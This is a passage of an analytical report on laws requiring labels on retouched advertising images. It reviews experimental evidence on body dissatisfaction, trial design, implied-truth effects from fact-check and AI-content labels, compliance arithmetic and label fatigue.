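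Some things do affect adolescents' body image. *Digital Media Use and Youth Body Image* reports that girls of 12 and 13 who took part in a digital media literacy programme at school were more satisfied with their bodies one week and eight weeks later than girls who did not. The summary also reports that seeing a mix of idealised and other bodies can protect 12- to 19-year-olds. So if a trial of labels on adolescents found no effect, it would be hard to argue that no intervention could have worked.

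Critics can also object that researchers made up the labels they tested. Label size is now a weak basis for this objection, since the largest label in the 2017 experiment covered 7% of the page and did not help. The wording was also close to what several countries had considered. But that label was a line of text, while the Norwegian mark has a standard design that people may come to recognise. Viewers might also take a real mark more seriously because they would know the law required it. Nobody seems to have tested the Norwegian mark's effect on body dissatisfaction.

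Another possible source of bias is that some participants saw through the cover story, which Bury and colleagues could not rule out. A participant who guesses that the researchers are testing a protective label may say she feels fine to please them. That would make the label look helpful, so it cannot easily explain why researchers mostly found no benefit.

A more natural experiment is feasible. Bury and colleagues suggest studying people who read magazines at the hairdresser's or in a doctor's waiting room. A researcher could put labelled copies of a magazine in a randomly chosen half of the waiting rooms and unlabelled copies in the rest, then ask all the readers the same few questions. Readers would choose what to look at and for how long, and few would guess the study's purpose.

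### Comparing Norway with its neighbours

Experiments of this kind still leave out deterrence, because the researcher decides which pictures people see. Only a study of a whole country could capture both deterrence and the label's effect on viewers, but nobody appears to have published measurements of body dissatisfaction from before and after a labelling law.

A comparison of Norway before and after July 2022 would not be enough, since social media, fashions and young people's mental health were changing anyway. The standard remedy is to subtract the change in a similar country without the law:

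effect = (Norway after − Norway before) − (neighbour after − neighbour before)

Suppose, with invented figures, that girls' average dissatisfaction rose from 48 to 50 in Norway and from 47 to 51 in Sweden. The increase was two points in Norway and four in Sweden, so the estimated effect of Norway's law is a reduction of two points. The Norwegian figures alone would have suggested that the law did harm.

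That estimate depends on the assumption that the two countries would have changed in parallel without the law. With several surveys from before 2022, researchers could check whether the gap between the countries had been stable. They could also repeat the calculation as if the law had begun in 2019, or as if Sweden had passed it. If those tests also showed effects of two points, the original estimate would be very weak evidence that the law had an effect.

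The harder problem is finding comparable data. The Norwegian Media Authority regularly surveys children about media. Digi.no's *Tenåringers mediebruk* reports that half of 13- to 18-year-olds in the authority's 2026 survey had seen content about how to become very thin, which measures what they see rather than how they feel. In Denmark, the children's charity Børns Vilkår asked nearly 2,700 pupils in the sixth and ninth grades about body ideals for *Børn og unge spejler sig i snævre kropsidealer på sociale medier* (2026). The two surveys cover different ages and use different questions, so the difference between their results would be meaningless. A proper comparison requires asking the same question of the same age groups in both countries, before and after the law.

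Denmark is also a risky comparison country for Norway. The bill in the Danish parliament was planned to take effect on 1 July 2025, so anyone using Danish figures from after that date must first check whether a similar rule applied there. Sweden and Finland would be alternatives if they had no labelling duty in the period. But advertising crosses all of these borders. If a Scandinavian brand stops retouching its pictures because of the Norwegian rule, Swedish girls benefit too, and the comparison understates the law's effect.

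Oslo needs to be analysed separately because its labelling rule for municipal advertising space came before the national one. If labels affected girls there, some of that effect would have occurred before the national rule began.

Because the estimate combines four averages instead of two, each of the four surveys needs about 31 ÷ *d*² people to detect an effect of size *d*, or about 3,100 for an effect of 0.1. A fairly successful label might have that effect if it were on every picture and everyone noticed it. But if advertisers label half of the pictures they should and half of the viewers notice the labels, the average effect falls to 0.025, and each survey needs about 50,000 people. A stronger deterrent effect would reduce the number of people needed, but nobody knows how strong that effect is.

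Kom24 reports few inspections, so Norwegian girls may have seen few labels and almost as much retouching as before. If researchers found no change in body dissatisfaction, they could not tell whether the rule didn't work or advertisers had ignored it, unless they also measured compliance over the same period.

It is too late to design a "before" survey for Norway, so researchers will have to rely on questions that earlier surveys happened to ask. A country that has not yet passed a law could get much better evidence by introducing the rule for posters and bus shelters in randomly chosen municipalities a year or two before the others. It could survey young people in all the municipalities with the same questions and check a sample of original image files during the trial. This would not work for online advertising, which reaches every municipality at once, so the trial would measure only part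 of the law's effect.

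## Checking whether the label makes viewers feel worse

Several researchers think the label makes some viewers feel worse. A label that doesn't help viewers may still be worth having if it costs little and discourages retouching, but that argument is much weaker if the label upsets some of them. Most of the researchers' evidence comes from small groups of women within larger experiments, and the best-supported findings concern labels that name a body part rather than plain labels.

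### Telling harm from failure

A label backfires if people who see a picture with it feel worse afterward than people who see the same picture without it. A rise in dissatisfaction among those who saw the label doesn't show that it backfired, because the picture may have caused the rise. The averages from Bury's 15-second experiment, with 40 women per group, show how easily the picture's effect can be mistaken for the label's.

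| Label | Dissatisfaction before | Dissatisfaction after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 49.1 | +1.7 |
| General | 54.2 | 57.7 | +3.5 |
| Naming body parts | 49.5 | 51.9 | +2.4 |

Women who saw the general label became 3.5 points more dissatisfied, but those who saw no label became 1.7 points more dissatisfied. The label's estimated effect is therefore only 1.8 points, a difference that could easily arise by chance in groups this small.

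A label can also fail without doing harm. Toulouse Business School (2017) describes research by Sylvie Borau and Marchelo Vinhal Nepomuceno in which women who detected airbrushing still processed the pictures as realistic and still wanted to look like the models. Knowing about the airbrushing did not protect them, but that doesn't mean it made them feel worse.

### Ways a label could do harm

A label about legs might make a woman look at the model's legs and then worry about her own. Labels that name a body part do make viewers look at it more. Bury found that among women who saw these labels, each extra percentage point of viewing time on the named parts was associated with 1.5 points more dissatisfaction afterwards. She found no such link in the other two groups.

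This evidence is weaker than it looks because Bury randomly assigned the labels but not how long each woman looked. A woman who is becoming unhappy about her legs may look at the model's legs for longer. The implied harm is also small. Women who saw these labels spent only 1.0 percentage point more of their time looking at the body parts they named than women who saw no label, which would add about 1.6 points of dissatisfaction. The table shows a difference of 0.7 points.

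A label might also do harm just by bringing appearance to mind, which could prompt viewers to compare themselves with the models. Bury reports that Tiggemann and colleagues (2013) found in their first experiment that women who saw labels made more of these comparisons than other women did. The difference was in the same direction in all three of Bury's experiments that measured comparison, although none gave a clear result. Weighting the three by their precision gives an increase of about 0.35 points on the seven-point scale, with a 95% interval from 0.10 to 0.60. This estimate leaves out the 2017 experiment, in which Tiggemann and colleagues found no clear difference.

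So labels may well prompt slightly more comparison. In Bury's experiments, each extra point of comparison went with 1.5 to 3.5 points more dissatisfaction. Even if comparison caused all of that extra dissatisfaction, a 0.35-point increase in comparison would add only about 0.5 to 1.2 points. In *Labelling fashion magazine advertisements*, the warning that pictures might make women feel bad and the statement that the model was underweight both increased comparison, but neither increased dissatisfaction.

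Bury suggests that the label may also change the kind of comparison women make. A woman may look at a model for ideas on improving her appearance, but the label may make her evaluate herself instead. An experiment by Veldhuis, Konijn and Seidell (2014), which Bury describes, fits this idea. Adolescent girls who read that the models were underweight became less dissatisfied, especially if they had low self-esteem. The benefit disappeared when the label also warned that such pictures might harm their self-image. However, neither label mentioned retouching.

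Selimbegović and Chatard (2015) tested whether a label makes negative thoughts come to mind more easily. In *Single exposure to disclaimers on airbrushed thin ideal images*, 48 female students saw a picture with a disclaimer, with a neutral sentence or with no text. The disclaimer said that someone had modified the image to alter a person's bodily appearance. Two weeks and two months later, all the women saw the same picture again without text. Reaction times indicated that negative thoughts came to mind more easily in the disclaimer group on all three occasions.

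The neutral sentence improves the experiment by ruling out the possibility that any text would have had the same effect. But if the groups were equal, each had only 16 women. An experiment that small can reliably detect only very large effects, so a positive result probably exaggerates the true effect. It is also surprising that an effect would last two months after a single viewing, although MacCallum and Widdows suggest that deeper processing of the picture could make it easier to recall. Even if negative thoughts came to mind more easily, the women were not necessarily more dissatisfied with their bodies.

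*Automatic social comparison* (Bocage-Barthélémy, Chatard and colleagues, 2018), a later study by some of the same researchers, complicates the explanation. It found that negative thoughts came to mind more easily after thin-ideal pictures when women's minds were busy with something else. If pictures do more harm when viewers pay little attention to them, a label that draws attention to the picture won't necessarily make viewers feel worse.

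Finally, a label might make the ideal more attractive because, as Jennifer Mills argues, people tend to want what they cannot have. Bury cites a 2006 experiment by Bissell in which women had a stronger desire to look like the swimsuit models after seeing a disclaimer on the pictures. These women had also read a statement about visual literacy beforehand, so the disclaimer may not have caused this. Bury also suggests that a label might discourage women, who could conclude that if even professional models need software to look good enough, an ordinary woman has no chance.

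### Which women were affected, and by how much

The best-known harm is to women who often compare their looks with other people's. Researchers measure this tendency by asking women to rate five statements, such as one about comparing themselves with others at parties, from 1 (never) to 5 (always). In 2013, Tiggemann and colleagues unexpectedly found that labels naming body parts increased dissatisfaction among women with high scores.

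Bury found a similar pattern in her experiment with 378 women, but only among the 126 who rated the advertisements' layout and creativity. In that group, dissatisfaction rose more steeply with the tendency to compare when the label named body parts than when there was no label, by 13.6 points for each point on the five-point comparison scale. On average, though, women who saw these labels ended up about 4 points less dissatisfied than women who saw none.

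Together, these figures give a rough estimate for different women. In Bury's other experiments, scores on the comparison scale had a standard deviation of about 0.7, which would make the label's effect:

- one standard deviation above average: −4.1 + 13.6 × 0.7 ≈ +5 points
- one standard deviation below average: −4.1 − 13.6 × 0.7 ≈ −14 points

The result that suggests harm to some women therefore also suggests a larger benefit to others. A benefit of 14 points is hard to believe, since seeing thin models raised dissatisfaction by only 3.5 points in the 2017 experiment. The estimate of harm comes from the same calculation, so it is probably exaggerated too. Only 42 women in this part of the experiment saw labels naming body parts, and about seven of them would normally score more than one standard deviation above average.

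A York University press release, *Disclaimers on retouched photos don't solve problem of negative body image* (2019), made the claim that labels harm at-risk women better known. The new "study" it refers to is McComb and Mills's review, not a further experiment. The review distinguishes four kinds of label: general labels, labels that name the altered body part, warnings about consequences, and statements that the model is underweight.

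The press release and the review differ on who was at risk. In the press release, McComb says that both warnings and labels naming body parts harmed women who were already very dissatisfied with their bodies. The abstract of *A systematic review on the effects of media disclaimers* reports that warnings harmed women with high dissatisfaction and internalisation, while labels naming body parts harmed women who often compared themselves with others. A regulator needs the abstract's more specific account, because a trial in the wrong group could miss the harm.

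McComb also says that women with restrictive eating habits ate less after seeing a warning. Her description matches the results of *Warning labels on fashion images* (2018), in which Kwan, Haynos and colleagues randomly assigned 118 female students to see fashion pictures with or without a label, then offered them snacks. The label had no overall effect on mood, body dissatisfaction or eating. But among women who reported restricting their food, those who saw the label ate an average of 170 kilocalories, compared with 286 for those who did not. This 40% difference (*d* of about 0.8) is a serious concern if it is real.

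Kwan and colleagues then asked the women to rate new pictures online once a week for four weeks. Women who saw labels became more concerned with appearance, but their mood and eating disorder symptoms did not differ from the other group's. Only 64 of the 118 women completed this part. If different kinds of women dropped out of the two groups, the groups were no longer comparable.

### How reliable the subgroup findings are

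A researcher who divides participants in enough ways will eventually find a group that a label seems to harm. With a 5% error rate and no true effect, the chance of at least one false positive in ten independent tests is:

1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 0.40

A subgroup finding is more convincing if the researchers predicted it, ran few other tests and found it again with new participants. Tiggemann and colleagues did not predict theirs. Bury expected labels naming body parts to work least well for women who often compare themselves with others, but she did not predict that this would depend on the instructions the women were given.

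The number of tests is also a concern. Across her four experiments, Bury reports 17 overall tests of whether the tendency to compare changed women's responses to labels, instructions or a message about retouching. Two had a p-value below 0.05. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as strong as the one observed if there is no true effect. If the tests were independent and there were no true effects, two or more such results would occur about 21% of the time. The finding on dissatisfaction was the stronger of the two, with a p-value of 0.006, but a strict correction for 17 tests would require a p-value below about 0.003.

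The other finding was that, among 60 women, labels naming a body part drew the gaze of those who often compare themselves with others more strongly than the gaze of the rest. Bury did not find this when she repeated the test with 120 women.

The table shows how the finding on dissatisfaction has fared.

| Experiment | Women | Label | Did women who compare a lot respond differently to it? |
|---|---|---|---|
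| Tiggemann and colleagues, 2013 | 120 and 114 | Naming body parts | Yes, they became more dissatisfied |
| Bury, women rated the layout | 126 | Naming body parts | Yes (p = 0.005) |
| Bury, women only looked | 126 | Naming body parts | Not clearly (p = 0.13) |
| Bury, women rated comparison statements | 126 | Naming body parts | Not clearly (p = 0.42) |
| Bury, 15-second experiment | 120 | Naming body parts | No sign of it (p = 0.97) |
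| Bury, message beforehand | 280 | General | Not clearly |
| Tiggemann and colleagues, 2017 | 320 | General | Not clearly (p = 0.11) |

The best argument for a real effect is that the two positive results came from similar procedures. In both, women rated features such as layout, which Bury thinks kept them too busy to undo a comparison. But the women who rated comparison statements were busy too, and the label did not clearly harm those among them who compare a lot. Women in the 15-second experiment also rated each advertisement, and they showed no sign of the pattern. That experiment used only four labelled advertisements, so the exposure may have been too weak.

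Another subgroup finding, taken at face value, suggests the opposite, that a large label protects vulnerable women. In the 2017 experiment, women who had internalised the thin ideal became more dissatisfied than other women when the pictures had no label or a small one, but not when the label was large. Tiggemann and colleagues were reluctant to conclude that the large label was protective, and thought it might have distracted everyone from the picture or annoyed women who had not internalised the ideal. They may be right, but it would be inconsistent to explain away this finding of benefit while accepting subgroup findings of harm.

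This evidence comes mainly from one laboratory, and the review by McComb and Mills repeats that laboratory's findings without adding new data. Other laboratories measured different things in different groups, such as snacking among restrictive eaters, so none of their studies was a replication.

### The case for caution

Bury concluded that labels naming body parts could do harm and that nobody should use them. Tiggemann and colleagues (2017) also advised against introducing labels on the evidence so far, partly because some kinds seemed to harm some women. Their reasoning doesn't require proof of harm, because even a modest chance that a label harms vulnerable women counts heavily against it if it has no demonstrated benefit to viewers.

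A label may also harm some viewers without changing the average. Suppose, with invented figures, that it makes one woman in five 8 points more dissatisfied and the other four 2 points less dissatisfied. The average effect is zero, so the label would seem harmless in an experiment that reports only averages. The women it makes more dissatisfied are also more likely to be at risk of an eating disorder, so a regulator may reasonably give their 8 points more weight.

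However, the harm is uncertain, and much of it depends on the label's wording. In the 2012 experiment by Slater and colleagues, even detailed labels helped on average, though nobody has replicated that result either. All these experiments leave out any benefit from deterring retouching. Bury herself warned against giving up on labels before anyone had studied them over a longer period.

Regulators have enough evidence to avoid labels that name a body part, since these have no proven benefit over plainer ones, but not enough to reject plain labels such as the French and Norwegian ones. The Israeli notice falls between these two types because it mentions slimming but doesn't have to name a body part. Mentioning slimming may help some women and harm others.

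### Watching for harm in a trial

Without running new experiments, researchers could first combine the original data from existing ones and test the same subgroup in the same way across all of them. They would have plenty of material. Babeș-Bolyai University reports that a recent review by Marius Mauer and Meda Mucundorfeanu covers 59 studies of measures against idealised and altered images, including labels.

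A new trial should specify its at-risk group before it starts. The obvious choice is women with a strong tendency to compare themselves with others if the label names a body part, and women already dissatisfied with their bodies if the label is a warning. The trial should measure that trait days before participants see any pictures. Bury measured it after showing the advertisements and acknowledged that this was not ideal, although the groups' average scores did not differ.

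The regulator also has to decide how much harm is too much. Suppose it will not accept a label that makes at-risk women 3 points more dissatisfied on the 100-point scale. If women rate their dissatisfaction before and after seeing the picture, and their scores vary as much as in Bury's largest experiment, the trial needs about 330 at-risk women for each version of the picture. If a quarter of all women are at risk, a general sample would need about 1,300 women per version to include that many, so recruiting at-risk women directly would cost much less.

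With 330 women per version, the 95% interval would extend about 2 points on either side of the estimate. The regulator could approve a label only if the whole interval is below 3 points. A label with no effect would pass this test about 80% of the time. A label found to cause "no significant harm" in a small trial would not pass, because the interval would be too wide.

The trial also needs a stopping rule, so that it stops showing at-risk women a label that is clearly hurting them. Checking the results repeatedly makes a false alarm more likely. With five checks, each with a 5% error rate, the chance rises to about 14%. A simple solution is to check only halfway through and at the end, with an error rate of 2.5% each time. If one version is clearly harmful at the halfway check, the researchers drop it and continue with the others.

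The trial should test the same pictures with no label, with the proposed label and with at least one alternative wording. A trial with only one label could show that it does harm, but not whether a different wording would avoid that harm. The researchers should measure mood and eating as well as body dissatisfaction, and choose in advance which one decides whether the label passes. Kwan and colleagues found their largest difference in how much women ate, which a questionnaire about body image would have missed.

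## Checking unlabelled pictures and repeated exposure

In most of the experiments so far, one group saw a label on every picture of a model, another group saw no labels, and each experiment lasted one sitting. Under a law, people see labelled and unlabelled pictures side by side for years. This can have two effects that a test of one labelled picture will miss. People may trust the unlabelled pictures more than they should, which psychologists call the implied-truth effect. They may also stop paying attention to the label (label fatigue).

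### What people infer from a missing label

The implied-truth effect comes from research on false news. After the 2016 American election, Facebook began attaching warnings to stories that fact-checkers had disputed. Fact-checkers can examine only a small part of what people post, so most false stories carry no warning. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) tested whether readers take a missing warning as a sign that someone has verified the story.

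In the first experiment, 5,271 Americans rated the accuracy of 24 headlines, half of them false. One group saw no warnings, while the other saw "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers" on six of the twelve false headlines. On a scale from 0 to 1, the warning lowered the perceived accuracy of those six by 0.032. It also raised the perceived accuracy of headlines without a warning by 0.011, with about the same increase for false headlines as for true ones.

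The second experiment used a much more conspicuous warning, the word "FALSE" in red across the picture, on three-quarters of the false headlines. A third group also saw "TRUE" on three-quarters of the true headlines. The 1,568 participants said whether they would consider sharing each story.

| Headlines | No stamps | "FALSE" stamps only | "FALSE" and "TRUE" stamps |
|---|---|---|---|
| False, stamped | – | 16.1% | 13.7% |
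| False, unstamped | 29.8% | 36.2% | 26.9% |
| True, unstamped | 40.9% | 44.5% | 35.2% |

When only false headlines had stamps, the unstamped false headlines gained 6.4 percentage points. Adding "TRUE" stamps turned this gain into a slight loss.

The researchers told participants in advance that an unstamped headline might not have been checked. Even so, 38.3% of the group that saw only "FALSE" stamps said afterwards that they thought fact-checkers had verified the unstamped headlines, compared with 16.0% of the group that saw both "FALSE" and "TRUE" stamps. A regulator therefore can't count on an information campaign to prevent this mistake.

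It made sense for participants who saw only "FALSE" stamps to trust unstamped headlines more, because 16 of those 20 headlines were true, compared with 16 of all 32. But they also trusted the four unstamped false headlines more. In the group with both stamps, four true and four false headlines had no stamp, so a missing stamp was no longer a clue to whether a headline was true.

### Unlabelled pictures beside AI-labelled ones

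First Draft's *There are lots of ways to label AI content* raised the question of whether labels on manipulated media might create an "implied un-manipulated effect". Several teams have since tested this with AI-content labels, and most found a small effect on unlabelled pictures.

Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026), in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, showed twelve Instagram-style posts to 877 German Instagram users. Six posts contained AI-made or AI-altered pictures, and two of the three groups saw labels on three of those six. Participants judged whether the event in each picture had really happened. Seeing labels raised the perceived authenticity of unlabelled pictures by 0.019 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 0.057 standard deviations (95% interval 0.014 to 0.100). A label lowered the perceived authenticity of the picture it was on by about five times as much.

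Greater trust in unlabelled pictures is helpful if they are genuine photographs but harmful if they are AI-generated. Pawelczyk and colleagues estimated a statistically significant gain of 0.024 for genuine photographs and a non-significant gain of 0.011 for unlabelled AI pictures. The two estimates did not differ reliably, so the gain for AI pictures could be close to zero or as large as the gain for genuine photographs.

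A larger project, *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, also found that labelling only some AI pictures made unlabelled content seem more authentic. Its two experiments on political news posts had 11,044 participants in total.

Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, asked 1,354 Americans and Europeans to judge claims in social media posts, some with AI-made pictures and some with ordinary photographs. People who saw AI labels on some of the posts were more likely to believe false claims that came with ordinary, unlabelled photographs. These photographs were real, so leaving them unlabelled was correct. Participants' mistake was to treat the missing label as evidence that the claim was true, when a real photograph can easily illustrate a false story.

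Viewers could make the same mistake with retouching labels. A missing label means at most that nobody digitally altered the person in a way the law covers. Make-up, flattering light or a strict diet may still have changed how the model looks.

Two studies found little or no effect on unlabelled items. In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, Altay and Gilardi (2024) showed one group labels on only half of the AI-written headlines and found no significant effect on the other half. They had not planned this test in advance. The AI label was also much weaker than a "False" label, with an effect of 2.7 percentage points on the headlines that carried it. If the effect on unlabelled headlines were a third as large, as with the news warnings, it would be less than one point, which their experiment could easily have missed.

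The other result, from *It Works When It Works* (Sanderson, Tucker and Zhong, 2025), is harder to dismiss. Earlier labels had almost no total effect on how people saw later, unlabelled AI pictures. The researchers attribute this to two opposing reactions. In their account, seeing labels led people to take unlabelled pictures as authentic, but also reminded them that fakes exist and made them more sceptical of everything. Estimating these reactions separately takes stronger assumptions than measuring their total, so the near-zero total is the firmer finding.

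If both reactions exist, their balance probably depends on the setting. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues in which people read identical Airbnb profiles, all written by humans. Telling them that AI had written a profile lowered their trust only if they believed they were seeing a mix of human and AI profiles. People evidently interpret a label partly by what surrounds it, and scrolling past hundreds of advertisements is a very different setting from rating twelve posts.

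### How compliance changes what a missing label means

How far a missing label misleads people depends on how many advertisers comply. Suppose that 60 of every 100 pictures are altered in a way that requires a label, and that nobody labels an unaltered picture. If 90% of the altered pictures have a label, 54 are labelled and 6 are not. The unlabelled pictures are then these 6 and the 40 unaltered ones, so the probability that an unlabelled picture is altered is 6 ÷ 46, or 13%. In general, if *a* is the share of pictures that are altered and *c* is the compliance rate:

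probability that an unlabelled picture is altered = *a*(1 − *c*) ÷ [*a*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *a*)]

| Compliance rate | Pictures with a label | Unlabelled pictures that are altered |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60% | 0% |
| 90% | 54% | 13% |
| 50% | 30% | 43% |
| 10% | 6% | 57% |
| 0% | 0% | 60% |

If advertisers alter 60% of pictures, a viewer who wrongly assumes that every advertiser complies will mistake some altered pictures for unaltered ones. She will be wrong about 13% of unlabelled pictures at 90% compliance, and about 57% at 10% compliance. She will also underestimate how common alteration is. At 10% compliance, only 6% of pictures carry labels, so she will conclude that advertisers alter only 6%.

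A viewer who knows the true compliance rate isn't misled by a missing label, but at 10% compliance she learns very little from it. It lowers her estimate of the probability of retouching only from 60% to 57%.

Which edits the law covers matters as much as whether advertisers comply. Suppose a law covers only slimming, a third of altered pictures contain slimming, and 90% of those are labelled. Then only 30% of all altered pictures are labelled, and an unlabelled picture still has a 51% chance of being altered. Advertisers can obey such a law almost perfectly and still leave viewers with a false impression, unless viewers know that "unlabelled" means only "not slimmed".

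If the law deters retouching, viewers have much more reason to trust unlabelled pictures, even if compliance is no higher. For example, if advertisers labelled half of their altered pictures and the law led them to cut retouching from 60% of pictures to 30%, the probability that an unlabelled picture was altered would fall from 43% to 18%.

The experiments also allow a rough estimate of the compliance rate at which labels start to do more good than harm to people's beliefs about altered pictures. The losses and gains cancel out when:

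compliance rate = gain for unlabelled items ÷ (gain for unlabelled items + drop for labelled items)

For the "FALSE" stamps, this rate is 6.4 ÷ (6.4 + 13.7), or 32%, close to Pennycook and colleagues' estimate of about one-third. For the AI labels in the German experiment, it is 0.019 ÷ (0.019 + 0.092), or 17%. Below these rates, labelling would make people more willing to share the average false headline, or more likely to believe the average AI picture, than no labelling.

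A market with very few labels probably doesn't reach these thresholds. The researchers measured the gain when half or three-quarters of the items in question had a label. Someone who almost never sees a label has little reason to think about the pictures without one. Pennycook and colleagues likewise expect a smaller effect if people believe that most headlines go unchecked. However, no country with a retouching law has published a compliance rate that would show whether it reaches the thresholds.

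### Would it happen with retouched bodies?

Nobody appears to have tested the implied-truth effect on retouched bodies. The usual design cannot test for it. In Bury's experiment with 280 women, for example, the labelled group saw a label on all eleven advertisements, so there were no unlabelled models whose realism the women could overestimate.

The effect could be larger than with news, because women who already assume that advertisements are retouched would learn little from a label but could learn more from a missing one. If a viewer is 95% sure that any given advertisement is retouched and believes that 90% of advertisers comply, then by the formula above a missing label should lower her certainty to about 66%, while a label can raise it by at most five percentage points.

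This depends on her trusting advertisers to obey the law. If she thinks that only half of them comply, a missing label lowers her certainty that a picture is retouched only from 95% to 90%, and she behaves much as before. People who distrust advertising may well distrust its labelling too. In the experiment by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, 67% of participants who saw only correct labels still thought that some AI pictures had gone unlabelled.

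Even if the effect occurs, it may matter little for body image, because perceived realism and comparison were only weakly correlated in Bury's experiment (0.23). If unlabelled pictures seemed 0.057 standard deviations more realistic, as in the German experiment, and the whole correlation came from realism increasing comparison, then comparison would rise by about 0.01 standard deviations (0.057 × 0.23), which is too little for any feasible experiment to detect.

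But if labels do not help the women who see them, even a small harm from unlabelled pictures would leave the average viewer worse off at any compliance rate below 100%, unless deterrence made up for it.

### Marking unaltered pictures

A regulator could instead require advertisers to label the pictures they have *not* altered. Some companies already do this by choice. The clothing brand Aerie stopped retouching its models in 2014 and said so in its advertising. In 2018, CVS introduced a "Beauty Mark" for pictures in which nobody had materially changed a person's shape, size, skin or other features. It later added a "digitally altered" label for other pictures in its shops.

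Labelling altered pictures may make viewers trust unlabelled ones too much, while marking unaltered pictures may make them suspect unmarked ones too much. Suppose again that 60% of pictures are altered, and that half of the unaltered ones are marked. An unmarked picture then has a 75% chance (60 ÷ 80) of being altered. Wrongly suspecting an unaltered picture seems less harmful to body image than wrongly trusting an altered one, and the suspicion gives honest advertisers a reason to use the mark.

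CVS uses both notices, much like the "TRUE" and "FALSE" stamps. If advertisers label half of 60 altered pictures and mark half of 40 unaltered ones, 30 altered and 20 unaltered pictures are left with neither notice. A picture without a notice is then 60% likely to be altered, the same as before the scheme began. The two notices cancel each other's side effect whenever their compliance rates are equal. If only 10% of altered pictures had a label but 90% of unaltered ones had a mark, viewers would have good reason to suspect any picture with neither.

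An "unaltered" mark is also easy to abuse. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) distinguishes signals that are hard to fake from conventional ones, such as self-declared AI labels, which are reliable only if other people enforce them. A self-declared "unretouched" mark is conventional, and a dishonest advertiser has more to gain from it than from leaving out a label, because it makes a retouched picture look certified. But a false mark is easier to investigate than a missing label, because it is an explicit claim about a known picture. An inspector can ask the advertiser for the original file without first guessing which of thousands of unlabelled pictures to suspect.

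Unlabelled pictures may be easier to check with a standard called C2PA, under which software adds a signed record of how a file was made and edited. YouTube uses such records to display "Captured with a camera" in the description of some videos. But the record disappears if someone takes a screenshot, so a missing record doesn't show whether a picture was edited. Advertisers would also still need to say whether a recorded edit changed the person or only the brightness.

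People may not believe a retouching label either, judging by a study of AI pictures. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 British adults a news article with either a real agency photograph or a matching AI picture. Some saw the photograph with a credit or the AI picture with a label, and others saw the pictures without them. Many participants thought the real photograph was AI-generated, and those who did rated the news outlet's quality about 10 percentage points lower. The credits and labels did little to correct mistaken beliefs about where a picture came from.

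The more basic objection is that viewers who believe an "unaltered" mark might feel worse. A thin model in a marked picture really looks like that, at least under studio lighting. By Festinger's reasoning, she is a more relevant standard of comparison than a digitally slimmed model. The mark should therefore help most where the models also vary in size.

The voluntary campaigns are hard to evaluate because a company that stops retouching also changes its pictures and often its choice of models. Comparing its new advertisements with its old ones therefore cannot show what the notice adds. Pappenheim and Gierl varied the notice and the picture separately, but they studied attitudes to brands. No evaluation of the CVS or Aerie campaign seems to have isolated the notice's effect on body dissatisfaction. A simple test would compare responses to the same unretouched pictures with and without the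 notice, once with thin models and once with models of different sizes.

### Two reasons people stop heeding a label

People can stop heeding a familiar label for two reasons. One is habituation, in which the brain responds less and less to something it encounters repeatedly, whether or not it is useful, so viewers no longer see the label. The other is learned irrelevance, in which viewers find from experience that the label doesn't help them decide anything, so they may still see it but not care.

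A new colour or shape, or a break from seeing the label, can revive fading attention. Neither will do much for a label that people ignore because they have found it useless. The regulator has to make that label more informative.

The best field evidence concerns computer security. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) recorded how people responded to more than 25 million browser warnings in Chrome and Firefox. People ignored about a tenth of Firefox's warnings about malicious software and fraudulent sites, and about a quarter of Chrome's. They ignored 70% of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections, compared with a third of Firefox's.

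Chrome users also clicked through the most common type of connection warning faster and more often than the rarer types. Their attention may have faded, or they may equally have learned that nothing bad happens when they proceed, because the common warnings are often false alarms. Click counts can't distinguish between these explanations.

Vance and colleagues (2018) came closer to doing so in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, which used brain scans and eye tracking to follow people's reactions to warnings over a five-day working week. Attention declined with repetition and partly recovered overnight, and it declined much less when the warnings kept changing their appearance. Recovery after a break and sensitivity to appearance both point to fading attention. In a second experiment, people installing apps on their phones over three weeks heeded the warnings less and less, but the decline was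 much smaller when the design varied.

Results for health warnings are more encouraging. Brewer and colleagues (2016) put either pictorial or ordinary text warnings on the cigarette packs of 2,149 American smokers for four weeks. During the trial, 40% of smokers with pictorial warnings tried to quit, compared with 34% of those with text warnings. A smoker may handle a pack many times a day, so frequent repetition evidently does not make every warning useless within a month.

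Evidence on browser warnings and smoking warnings does not transfer directly to retouching labels. A browser warning blocks the screen until the user makes a choice, while a retouching label lets the viewer scroll on, so attention to the label may fade sooner. A smoker can also act on a warning by quitting, whereas a viewer can only try to stop comparing herself with the model, which may not be under her control.

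Once a viewer knows the Norwegian retouching mark, she can recognise it by its shape at a glance without reading it each time, much as drivers recognise road signs. Shorter glances at a familiar label therefore don't prove fatigue. A test for fatigue should check whether she can still say which pictures had the label and whether it still affects what she thinks of them.

Whether people noticed the label is just as important, because they can't tire of a label they haven't seen. Höltervennhoff and colleagues also held discussions with 18 people, many of whom had never noticed AI labels on platforms that already used them. A survey that finds low awareness five years after a law takes effect can't show fatigue unless an earlier survey found higher awareness.

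The study by Kwan and colleagues is the closest to a long-term test of retouching labels, but its four weekly sessions are far too few to imitate a social media feed. A girl who sees 100 advertisements a day, half of them labelled, would see more labels in one morning than participants in the 2017 Flinders experiment saw in total.

### Repetition also works on the picture

A retouched picture may become more convincing with repeated viewing, even as its label becomes less effective. People tend to judge a statement truer when they have encountered it before. In *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing*, participants rated repeated statements as truer than new ones even when the researchers had labelled them as advertising the first time. Repetition may affect pictures similarly. AFTAU's *TAU study highlights risks of using AI in visual media* describes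 Tel Aviv University research in which real and AI-made pictures seemed more real to people who had seen them before.

Both studies are about belief and neither involved bodies, but they suggest a problem for labels on long campaigns. If a woman sees the same retouched poster every day for a month, the label's message stays the same while the body becomes more and more familiar. An experiment that shows each advertisement once can't detect this, but researchers could easily add a group that sees the same labelled pictures on several days.

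### Common labels or rare ones

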